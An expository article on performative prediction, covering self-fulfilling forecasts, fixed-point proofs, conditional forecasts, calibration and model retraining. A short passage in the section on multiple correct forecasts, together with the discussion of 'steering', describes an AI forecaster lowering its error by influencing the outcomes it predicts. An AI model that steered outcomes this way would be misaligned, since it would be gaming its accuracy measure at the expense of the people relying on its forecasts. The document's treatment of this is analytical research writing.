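# Predictions and AI advice that change the outcomes they predict

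## How a prediction can change its own outcome

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. A forecast about people can change what they do if it reaches them or someone with power over them, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on such predictions, gives two everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic builds up.

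In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never produce reliable economic forecasts, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome. Other scholars replied in the 1950s that a published forecast can still come true under certain conditions.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose announcement or use makes the predicted outcome more likely. The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable, set in 1932, about a healthy bank. A rumor spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors. Some of them withdraw their money, the growing lines alarm the others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Without the rumor, it would have survived for many years.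 Yet anyone who spread the rumor could cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right from the start, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses a bank run to show how a belief can make itself true. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws their money. This leads another depositor to believe and do the same. Each withdrawal gives the next person more reason to follow, and together the withdrawals make the bank fail. The depositors think their belief was a response to the bank's insolvency, when it was the cause. Biggs makes this mistake part of the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain. Drivers there keep left because they expect others to, and they know that this is the reason.

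A prediction is self-defeating if announcing or using it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and left it to a footnote. Warnings are the familiar kind. People hear of a danger and take precautions that avert it. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel 2026, *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*) gives the snow leopard as an example. Decades ago, many scientists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and other organizations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the snow leopard no longer endangered.

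### Three routes of influence

People sometimes react to predictions about themselves. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) ran an experiment in which some participants learned how an algorithm had scored them. Their behavior moved toward the scores, even though the scores were badly wrong.

A prediction can also change its outcome when a decision-maker acts on it, even if the person it concerns never sees it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the research, describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults.

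Finally, a prediction can change how its outcome is recorded. If a police department sends extra patrols to a neighborhood that its software has marked as a likely crime "hotspot", the officers will see and record more offenses there, even if the residents behave as before. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes this effect on the measurement from an effect on the thing measured, and the two can be opposite. If the patrols deter offenders, crime will be lower than it would have been, but recorded offenses may still rise. The forecast is then self-defeating as a forecast of crime but self-fulfilling as a forecast of recorded crime. If the department later trains its software on those records, it creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

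### From predictions to recommendations

A prediction states what will happen, while a recommendation names something to do. Unlike the prediction "You will enjoy this job," the recommendation "Take this job" cannot turn out false, at least on its face. But people seldom accept a recommendation unless they think it implies a forecast that following it will go well, or at least better than the alternatives. An adviser also intends to influence events, whereas a forecaster may do so by accident.

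A recommendation contains a conditional forecast, which makes a separate prediction for each action the person might take. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between keeping old software and deploying an update. An expert gives the old version a 70% chance of meeting or exceeding its target, a 25% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a major one. For the update, the chances are 75%, 5% and 20%. Someone who cares only about the chance of success would deploy the update, but someone who especially wants to avoid a major failure would keep the old version. A recommendation to keep the old version therefore combines two forecasts with a judgment about which failures matter.

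Events can test only the forecast for the option that was chosen. If the decision-maker keeps the old software, nobody finds out how the update would have performed, so an error in the forecast for the update goes unnoticed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that if the client always follows the advice, and only the outcome of the chosen action is visible, the advice itself determines what evidence exists for judging it.

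### The response function and the counterfactual baseline

The response function gives, for each forecast p that a forecaster could issue, the real chance f of the outcome after the forecaster issues it. For rain the function is flat, since the real chance stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. It can slope upward when a newspaper publishes the chance of a bank failing within the month. If the newspaper prints 1%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 1%. If it prints 40%, enough of them rush to withdraw their money that the real chance becomes 90%, and if it prints 90%, the real chance becomes 97%. For a warning that people heed, the function slopes downward. The higher the announced chance of a wheat glut, the more growers plant something else, so the real chance falls. A forecast that equals the real chance it produces, like the newspaper's 1%, is a fixed point.

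The counterfactual baseline is what would have happened without the prediction or advice. This differs from what happens after a forecast of 0%, because announcing that a bank cannot fail is also a forecast and might calm depositors or alarm them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, to be studied like any other act that changes an outcome. It cites the real-estate site Zillow, whose price estimates affect sale prices. Once a seller has seen the estimate, no one can observe what the house would have sold for without it.

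### Definitions in dispute

That difficulty divides philosophers. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck proposed a counterfactual test: a prediction affects itself if it would have been true when kept private and is false when published, or the reverse. (Buck added that people must believe the prediction and act on it, and that something about its publication or effects must be out of the ordinary.) Harel objects that no scientist can check what would have happened, and puts a comparison over time in its place. On Harel's account a theory is self-defeating when four things hold:

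1. An earlier prediction from the theory was true and a later one, about the same quantity, was false.
2. The relevant agents believed the later prediction.
3. That belief explains how they reacted.
4. Their reaction was enough to make the later prediction false.

Harel illustrates a self-defeating theory with an example from Buck. An economist's theory predicts wheat prices correctly as long as it is unpublished. After publication, growers read that a glut is coming and plant less wheat, so the price ends up above the forecast. A self-fulfilling theory works the other way, in that it is false if unpublished and true if published.

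Anyone with the price records can make the comparison over time, but it doesn't remove the need for a counterfactual. A drought could also have raised the price in the year of publication, so an investigator still has to work out what the growers' reaction did on its own to establish the fourth condition. The snow leopard example raises the same problem, since a zoologist's good record with other species cannot prove that this one was about to disappear. The baseline can sometimes be established, however. Biggs regards experiments as the strongest evidence in this area. Researchers give the prediction to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and compare the results. Harel's objection is strongest for single events, such as the failure of one bank in one year.

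Definitions of a self-fulfilling prediction also differ on whether anybody has to believe it. Harel imagines a scholar who forecasts how many articles will appear in a certain group of journals and publishes the forecast in one of them, so that the article itself brings the total up to the predicted number. Under a popular definition from the 1970s, this prediction is self-fulfilling because its publication helped to make it true. Harel excludes it because nobody reacted to what it said. Requiring belief rules out such cases, but the requirement is hard to apply to automated systems. A lender's software can raise an interest rate based on a score without any person forming a belief about the applicant. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* requires only that someone or something treat the prediction as credible enough to use, and this looser condition fits deployed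 models better. Harel allows that advanced AI systems could in principle count as agents, but holds that humans are the only agents known so far.

Merton's definition also required the belief to be false at the outset. That works for a rumor but not for a percentage, because a 40% forecast of a bank failure is not simply true or false. Harel credits the philosopher Matthew Kopec with a version that applies to any kind of forecast, because it requires only that publishing the prediction changed the probability of the event.

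Merton thought the power of a prediction to change its own outcome was "peculiar to human affairs", since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not move the comet. Harel gives a counterexample in which a physicist calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who believes the calculation invents a way to stop it. The prediction is about a physical object, but it fails because someone was able to act on that object.

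### Calibration and squared error

Forecasters commonly check their work using calibration and squared error. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Squared error scores each forecast separately. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

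If the real chance of the event is f, then the error is (1 − p)² with probability f and p² with probability 1 − f. The expected error is therefore

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2fp + p² = f(1 − f) + (f − p)².

The term f(1 − f) is the outcome's own unpredictability. It peaks at 0.25 when the chance is even and vanishes when the outcome is certain. The term (f − p)² is the forecast's inaccuracy. With the newspaper's forecasts from above, and a coin toss for comparison, the figures are:

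| Event | Forecast p | Real chance f | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Inaccuracy (f − p)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bank failure | 1% | 1% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Bank failure | 40% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| Bank failure | 90% | 97% | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.034 |

The coin forecaster made no mistake but scores about seven times worse than a newspaper that printed 90% and ruined a sound bank. In ordinary forecasting, nobody can reduce the outcome's unpredictability, so a forecaster can improve the score only by making p more accurate. When f depends on p, a forecaster can also improve the score by pushing the outcome toward certainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. The error falls because the outcome has changed, whereas in learning it falls because the forecaster has found out more about the outcome.

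A forecast that influences its own outcome can be perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly. Suppose the real chance of an event always equals whatever the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but announcing 50% makes the outcome a coin toss, with a squared error of 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% makes the outcome certain and leaves no error. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of calibration, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have an error at least as large as that of any alternative model. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that such a predictor had no influence on events and was simply very good.

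### Accuracy, causation and value

Whether a prediction was accurate, whether it caused the outcome, and whether the outcome was good are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. *Making a Murderer*, by Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, discusses a defendant who goes to prison because a risk-assessment tool labels them as likely to reoffend. Imprisonment is then the main cause of the crimes they go on to commit. The label is accurate, but it helps cause the crimes, and the outcome is bad.

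A track record alone cannot separate these cases. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a hypothetical case in which two police captains receive the same hotspot forecasts, which a software bug has made essentially random. Both captains check the forecasts against the outcomes equally carefully. One sends extra officers to the hotspots, finds that recorded crime is higher there, and trusts the software more. The other changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, sees that the forecasts are worthless, and can start looking for the fault.

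A good outcome can also make a prediction inaccurate. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, and staff arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the prediction is wrong but has served its purpose. An evaluator who compared this model with the courtroom tool on accuracy alone would count the patient's recovery as an error and the defendant's new crime as a correct prediction.

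## When a published forecast can still be correct

Morgenstern was pessimistic because if a forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes a new figure, people will react to that one as well, and so on, seemingly without end. A quarter of a century later, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani challenged this reasoning in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which forecasters keep to themselves, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change people's behavior and still come true.

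Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls. Polls can shift votes toward parties that are leading (the bandwagon effect) or toward parties that are trailing (the underdog effect), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues define the terms in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point to the underdog effect for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 54%, the candidate gets 52%. Publishing 52% would produce 53%, and publishing 53% would produce 52.5%. But a pollster who publishes 52⅔% will be right, because the candidate then loses one and a third points and gets 52⅔%.

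A correct public forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. Suppose the real chance of an event is always 1 minus the forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 will move to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever, yet a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct from the start. The corrections in the previous example do close in on the right answer, and Buck thought such convergence was why correct public forecasts are possible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this an "admittedly tempting mistake".

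### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning its graph has no breaks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The possible forecasts run along the bottom edge, from 0 to 1. The height of the graph above each forecast shows the real chance that the forecast produces, also from 0 to 1. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right contains every point where the forecast equals the real chance.

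At a forecast of 0, the real chance cannot be less than 0, so the response function's curve starts on or above the diagonal. At a forecast of 1, the real chance cannot be more than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

In symbols, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the gap between the real chance and the forecast. Then g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0, so if g is continuous, it equals zero at some p by the intermediate value theorem. For forecasts of several quantities, such as the vote shares of five parties, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this idea to more dimensions.

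The outcome must also have limits. If a price always ended up one dollar above the published forecast, the response would be continuous but no forecast would be right. Probabilities and vote shares have limits by definition.

For a worked example, suppose a charity is running an appeal, and donors give more readily when they expect it to reach its target. A forecaster publishes the chance of success, and the response function is

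real chance = 0.36 + 0.4 × forecast.

| Forecast | Real chance | Real chance minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | +0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.24 |

A correct forecast p must satisfy p = 0.36 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.36 and the only correct forecast is p = 0.6. Forecasts below 0.6 are too pessimistic even though they discourage donors, and forecasts above 0.6 are too optimistic even though they encourage them.

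There is only one solution because the real chance rises more slowly than the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that there is exactly one fixed point if the real chances never move by more than a fixed fraction of the change in the forecast. Here that fraction is 0.4. A continuous response that slopes downward also has exactly one fixed point, however steep it is, because the curve falls while the diagonal rises. So even a warning that people heed has a correct version, as long as their response changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, made a slightly weaker claim, that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves.

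### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction. In their view, a forecaster who understands a market well enough to make a correct private forecast can also publish a correct one.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a public forecaster needs to know more, because finding the correct forecast requires knowing the whole response function, including how much people will believe the announcement. Suppose the charity's donors took the forecast only half as seriously, so that the real chance was 0.36 + 0.2 × forecast. The correct forecast would then be 0.45. If the forecaster misjudged the donors' trust and published 0.6, the real chance would be 0.48. Palacio-Vera also cites a 1964 study of farm prices by Rothschild, in which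 the price settles if the public forecast is perfect but never reaches equilibrium otherwise.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives a more hopeful result for some situations. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do. Drivers choosing between roads are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. The model assumes that everyone revises their expectations after a forecast turns out wrong. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe the forecasts.

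In some markets, even a well-informed forecaster may have no correct forecast to publish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that unless a public prediction draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 proof still holds under its own assumptions, but their conclusion that publication adds no major difficulty was too strong.

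### When the response jumps

The cosmologist John Barrow raised a different objection in a 1998 letter, arguing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. Nobody can cast a fraction of a vote, so the response to a poll moves in steps. This matters little in a large electorate, because one voter among a million changes the result by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If voters change their minds at different forecast levels, the response function moves in tiny steps, and some forecast will come within one step of being right.

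The objection is stronger when many people change their behavior at the same forecast value, or when a single decision-maker has such a threshold. Suppose a forecaster publishes the risk that a river will flood a town's main street. The council puts up temporary barriers whenever the forecast is 0.2 or more. The risk is 0.1 with the barriers and 0.3 without them.

If the forecaster publishes a number below 0.2, the barriers stay in storage and the risk is 0.3, which is higher than the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0.2 or more, the barriers go up and the risk is 0.1, which is lower than the forecast, so no published number can be correct. In the drawing, the response function drops from above the diagonal to below it at 0.2 without touching it. The best available forecasts, at the threshold or just under it, miss by about 0.1 even if the forecaster knows the response function perfectly.

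Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but one can also exist when there is a jump. If the barriers reduced the risk only to 0.25, a forecast of 0.25 would trigger the precautions and match the risk that remained.

### Forecasts for each possible response

The flood forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two risks, 0.1 with precautions and 0.3 without. This conditional forecast is correct whatever the council does with it, because it may well affect the decision to put up the barriers but not how well they work.

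*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves when this method is certain to work. It starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what may influence what, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. The diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast exactly when the variable that the forecast conditions on separates the forecast from the outcome. This means that once someone knows the variable's value, learning which forecast the forecaster issued tells them nothing more about the outcome.

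In the flood example, separation requires two things. First, the forecast must affect flooding only through the barriers. If shopkeepers who read a high forecast also clear the drains, the risk with barriers up will depend on the forecast. Second, nothing unrecorded may affect both the barriers and the flooding. Suppose the mayor also puts up barriers after a private call about heavy rain upstream. If the barriers go up despite a low forecast, the mayor must have had such a call, so a flood is more likely than when they go up because of a high forecast. The risk with barriers up again varies with the forecast, even though the forecast affects flooding only through the barriers.

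If separation fails, at least one response that fits the diagram makes every forecast incorrect, but other responses may still allow a correct one. For example, separation fails for the charity's forecaster, who conditions on nothing and influences the outcome directly, yet a forecast of 0.6 is correct. The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who knows which influences exist but not how large they are.

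In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing always leads to few cases, and its absence always leads to many. Any forecast above one half therefore prevents the cases it predicts, and any other forecast lets them happen. The forecaster can instead publish a conditional forecast that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, and the forecast is correct. Climate scientists make this kind of forecast when they predict temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Some Covid-19 forecasters used another approach, predicting only over periods so short that new policies would have little time to affect the numbers.

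As with the software update, we can check only the forecast for the action that people take. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of following it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that have no chance of following it. Separation guarantees that a forecast correct in both senses exists, but not that a forecaster will want to report it.

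### Forecasts that pass statistical tests

Perdomo handles jumps another way, by letting the forecaster choose between numbers at random. If the flood forecaster publishes 0.2 on half of all occasions and 0.199 on the other half, the barriers go up half the time. The street therefore floods on 20% of occasions, which matches the average forecast almost exactly.

Perdomo's standard is stricter than requiring the average forecast to match the average outcome. It uses a set of statistical tests, each of which takes the facts of a case, the forecast and an outcome. It compares the tests' results on real outcomes with their results on simulated outcomes, drawn at random using the forecaster's own probabilities. If each test gives the same average result on both, the forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth by those tests. For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to requiring calibration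 within every group and at every forecast level that the tests cover.

Perdomo proved that, given enough data, a forecaster can always come as close to this standard as desired without knowing the response function. The result requires only that outcomes stay within fixed limits, so it holds no matter how sharply the response function jumps. Earlier theorems excluded such jumps, but school counselors often create them by giving extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a cutoff.

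One suitable method is K29, an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each forecast it might give in a new case, K29 adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. If the total is zero or more at a forecast of 1, past forecasts near 1 in similar cases were too low or about right, so K29 announces 1. If the total is zero or less at a forecast of 0, it announces 0. Otherwise, it finds and announces a forecast at which the total is zero. Such a forecast exists because the weights change smoothly, so the total cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. This is the pencil argument again, but the curve now comes from the forecaster's own records, so the argument holds even if the public's response jumps.

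Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot reinforce the old ones, and the average error on each test shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. Perdomo builds the final predictor by keeping the forecasting rule from every round and picking one at random for each new case.

The guarantee covers only the tests on the list. K29's tests change smoothly with the forecast, so they treat 0.199 and 0.2 almost alike. Someone who sorted the flood records by exact forecast would find floods after 30% of the 0.199 forecasts and 10% of the 0.2 forecasts.

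The randomized flood forecasts are also a poor guide for the council. They lead it to put up barriers on a random half of occasions, although barriers would reduce the risk by the same amount every time. To decide whether barriers are worth their cost, the council needs to know that they lower the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, which it cannot learn from either published number.

Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts can be very inaccurate also uses a jump. The real chance is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will pass the tests with a squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0 or announcing 1 would each give an error of only 0.01, even though the event almost never happens after a forecast of 0 and almost always happens after a forecast of 1.

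### More than one correct forecast

A response function can also cross the diagonal several times. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct forecasts of a run. A newspaper could publish any of the three and be right, but its choice would change the risk to depositors' savings. Oesterheld and colleagues still treat fixed points as a standard of honesty, because people can only rely on a forecast if it is close to the real chance. But they add that an AI forecaster should ideally not consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. Another option is to use such a system only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

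This difficulty is worst where people copy one another. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. No settled outcome existed before the announcement, so the forecaster's success is better evidence of their credibility than of their knowledge.

Sometimes every correct forecast leads to a bad outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies people who must decide whether to contribute to a group effort that succeeds only if enough of them do. They trust the forecast completely and choose their best response to what it predicts the others will do. If no group can succeed with a single contributor, "nobody will contribute" is always a self-fulfilling forecast, since each person concludes that contributing alone would be useless. In one of the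 examples, it is the only self-fulfilling forecast, so a forecaster can lead every group to succeed, but only by publishing a false forecast.

Conditional forecasts remove some of this ambiguity. Where the separation condition holds, there is exactly one correct conditional forecast, so the forecaster can't steer the outcome by choosing among correct forecasts. The flood forecaster states the risk with and without the barriers, and the council decides whether to use them. Conditional forecasts help less with bank runs. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the chance of a run with and without a central bank guarantee on deposits. Depositors also read the forecast and can withdraw their money whatever the central bank decides, so 10%, 60% and 90% could all still be correct forecasts for the case without a guarantee. The newspaper could also condition on how many depositors withdraw, but that is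 what each depositor wants to know.

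## Retraining, stable models and models with the lowest error

The charity's forecaster publishes one number per appeal. A bank's credit model scores thousands of applicants, and the bank trains it again whenever enough new repayment records arrive. Engineers usually treat retraining as maintenance: the data drift away from those the model learned from, so someone fits a new model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when the model itself causes the drift, so that each new model shifts the data again. They asked whether retraining ever settles down, and how good the resulting model is. (The other two authors were Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, whose later survey has almost the same title.)

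### The framework

A model's parameters, written θ (theta), are its adjustable numbers, such as the weight a credit model gives to income. The distribution map D turns θ into D(θ), the distribution of the data the model will receive once it is in use. If nobody reacts to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D, and read "argmin" as "the θ that makes the following quantity smallest". The framework then needs four definitions:

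| Term | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The model's average error on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Performatively optimal model | θ_PO = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ)) | The model with the lowest performative risk |
| Performatively stable model | θ_PS = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) | The best model for the data that it produces itself |
| Repeated risk minimization | θ_(t+1) = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ_t)) | Retraining: fit the best model to the data that the last model produced |

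The formula for the optimal model contains θ twice, so anyone searching for that model has to allow for how each candidate would change the data. In the two formulas below it, the data stay fixed while the engineer looks for the best fit.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never provide a reason to change it. Engineers can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the new model does better. They can't test whether a model is optimal this way, because data collected under one model don't show how people would behave under another.

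### Retraining the charity's forecast

For the charity, the model is a single number p, and the real chance of success is 0.36 + 0.4 × forecast. Suppose the forecaster covers many similar appeals, publishes the same forecast for each, and then replaces it with the share that succeeded. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts run as follows:

| Forecast p | Real chance f | Unpredictability f(1 − f) | Inaccuracy (f − p)² | Expected squared error |
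|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (start) | 0.720 | 0.2016 | 0.0324 | 0.2340 |
| 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.2281 | 0.0052 | 0.2333 |
| 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.2358 | 0.0008 | 0.2366 |
| 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.2384 | 0.0001 | 0.2385 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.600 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| 0.8 (optimal) | 0.680 | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.2320 |

Retraining ends with a larger error than it started with, even though each new forecast is the best one for the latest data. Retraining removes the inaccuracy, but as the forecast falls, donors become discouraged and the result of an appeal becomes harder to predict.

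To find the forecast with the lowest error, substitute f = 0.36 + 0.4p into the formula for expected squared error, f − 2fp + p². This gives

PR(p) = 0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of success by 12 percentage points, but it encourages enough donors to more than make up for that inaccuracy.

The proofs from the 1950s had no such conflict because they concerned quantities such as a candidate's share of the vote, where a correct forecast leaves no error. A yes-or-no outcome remains uncertain even when the forecast is correct, and the forecast can affect how uncertain it is.

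Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, and the real probability is ½ + μ + εθ. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The stable and optimal models are

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

The charity's appeal is such a coin with μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4. The stable value is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, which gives a forecast of 0.6, and the optimal value is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, which gives a forecast of 0.8. If ε is zero, the two formulas give the same value. As ε grows toward 0.5, the optimal forecast moves away from 0.5 much faster than the stable one, because an outcome is easier to predict the further its probability is from 0.5.

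### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

1. The distribution map is ε-sensitive, which means that changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data by at most εd. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much of the data has to move and how far. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is just the change in the outcome's chance.
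2. The loss (the penalty for an error) is β-jointly smooth. Its slope, the rate at which the loss changes with θ, varies by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
3. The loss is γ-strongly convex. Plotted against θ, it forms a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ per unit, so the bowl has no flat stretch at the bottom.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

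distance after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × distance at the start.

To see why, take two models whose parameters differ by d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their two bowls differ by at most βεd at any point. Because each bowl's slope rises by at least γ per unit, their lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its bowl, so it multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1 and one of the two is the stable model, which retraining leaves in place, the other moves closer to it.

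For squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the factor is ε. The charity's forecast starts 0.3 away from the stable value, and the gap shrinks to 0.12, 0.048 and 0.019 over the next three rounds. After seven rounds it is below 0.001. The fixed-point argument shows only that a correct forecast exists, but here a forecaster can reach it without knowing the response function.

The theorem assumes that each round of retraining uses the complete data, but a bank learns about its borrowers a few at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two schedules for releasing models in this case. With greedy deployment, the bank releases an updated model after every new case, while with lazy deployment it collects many cases between releases. Both schedules converge if ε is below γ/β and the random variation in the data is limited. Greedy deployment works particularly well when people react weakly to the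 model, and lazy deployment is faster when they react strongly. Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases but more data.

### When retraining fails

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The flood forecaster's response function jumps at the forecast that triggers the barriers, so the sensitivity condition fails. Retraining therefore alternates between forecasts of 0.3 and 0.1 forever.

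A smooth reaction can also be too strong for retraining to settle. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give the example of a quantity that averages ε times its forecast. Each round of retraining multiplies the forecast by ε. If ε is 1.5, a forecast of 10 becomes 15, then 22.5, and keeps growing, although a forecast of 0 would have been right on average.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weakly people react. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is a small fraction of θ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome multiplied by θ. For any fixed nonzero outcome, the loss is a straight line in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, the line slopes upward and retraining sets θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so the line slopes downward and retraining sets θ to 1.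 θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1 and never reaches the stable value of 0. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining fails with a loss that is strongly convex but not smooth.

A credit simulation tested the theory using records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, but these changes did not affect whether they would default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly but did not converge when they reacted strongly. A variant that makes one small adjustment per round also converged for weak reactions, even though none of the reaction strengths tested met the theorem's condition for that variant. Retraining can therefore work in cases where the theory does not guarantee it.

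### When the stable model is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart stable and optimal models can be:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the charity, L is 1, because switching the outcome from failure to success changes the squared error by at most 1. The bound is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.4/2 = 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.2. When people barely react, ε is close to zero and the stable model is nearly optimal.

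For stronger reactions the bound can be too loose to mean anything. Miller and colleagues prove that the only stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all the models available. This can happen in the charity example if donors react more strongly. Suppose the real chance is 0.2 + 0.6 × forecast. The stable forecast is 0.5, which makes each appeal a coin toss with an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0 produces a success rate of 20% and an error of 0.2. A forecast of 1 produces a success rate of 80% and the same error of 0.2. In general the error is

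PR(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²,

an upside-down bowl with its peak at the stable forecast. Since ε is 0.6, below the limit of 1, retraining is certain to converge to that peak. From 0.9 it moves to 0.74, then 0.644, and on toward 0.5, while the error climbs from 0.218 to 0.25.

In a similar counterexample from Miller and colleagues, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The difference in error between the stable and optimal models can be made arbitrarily large by widening the range of permitted models.

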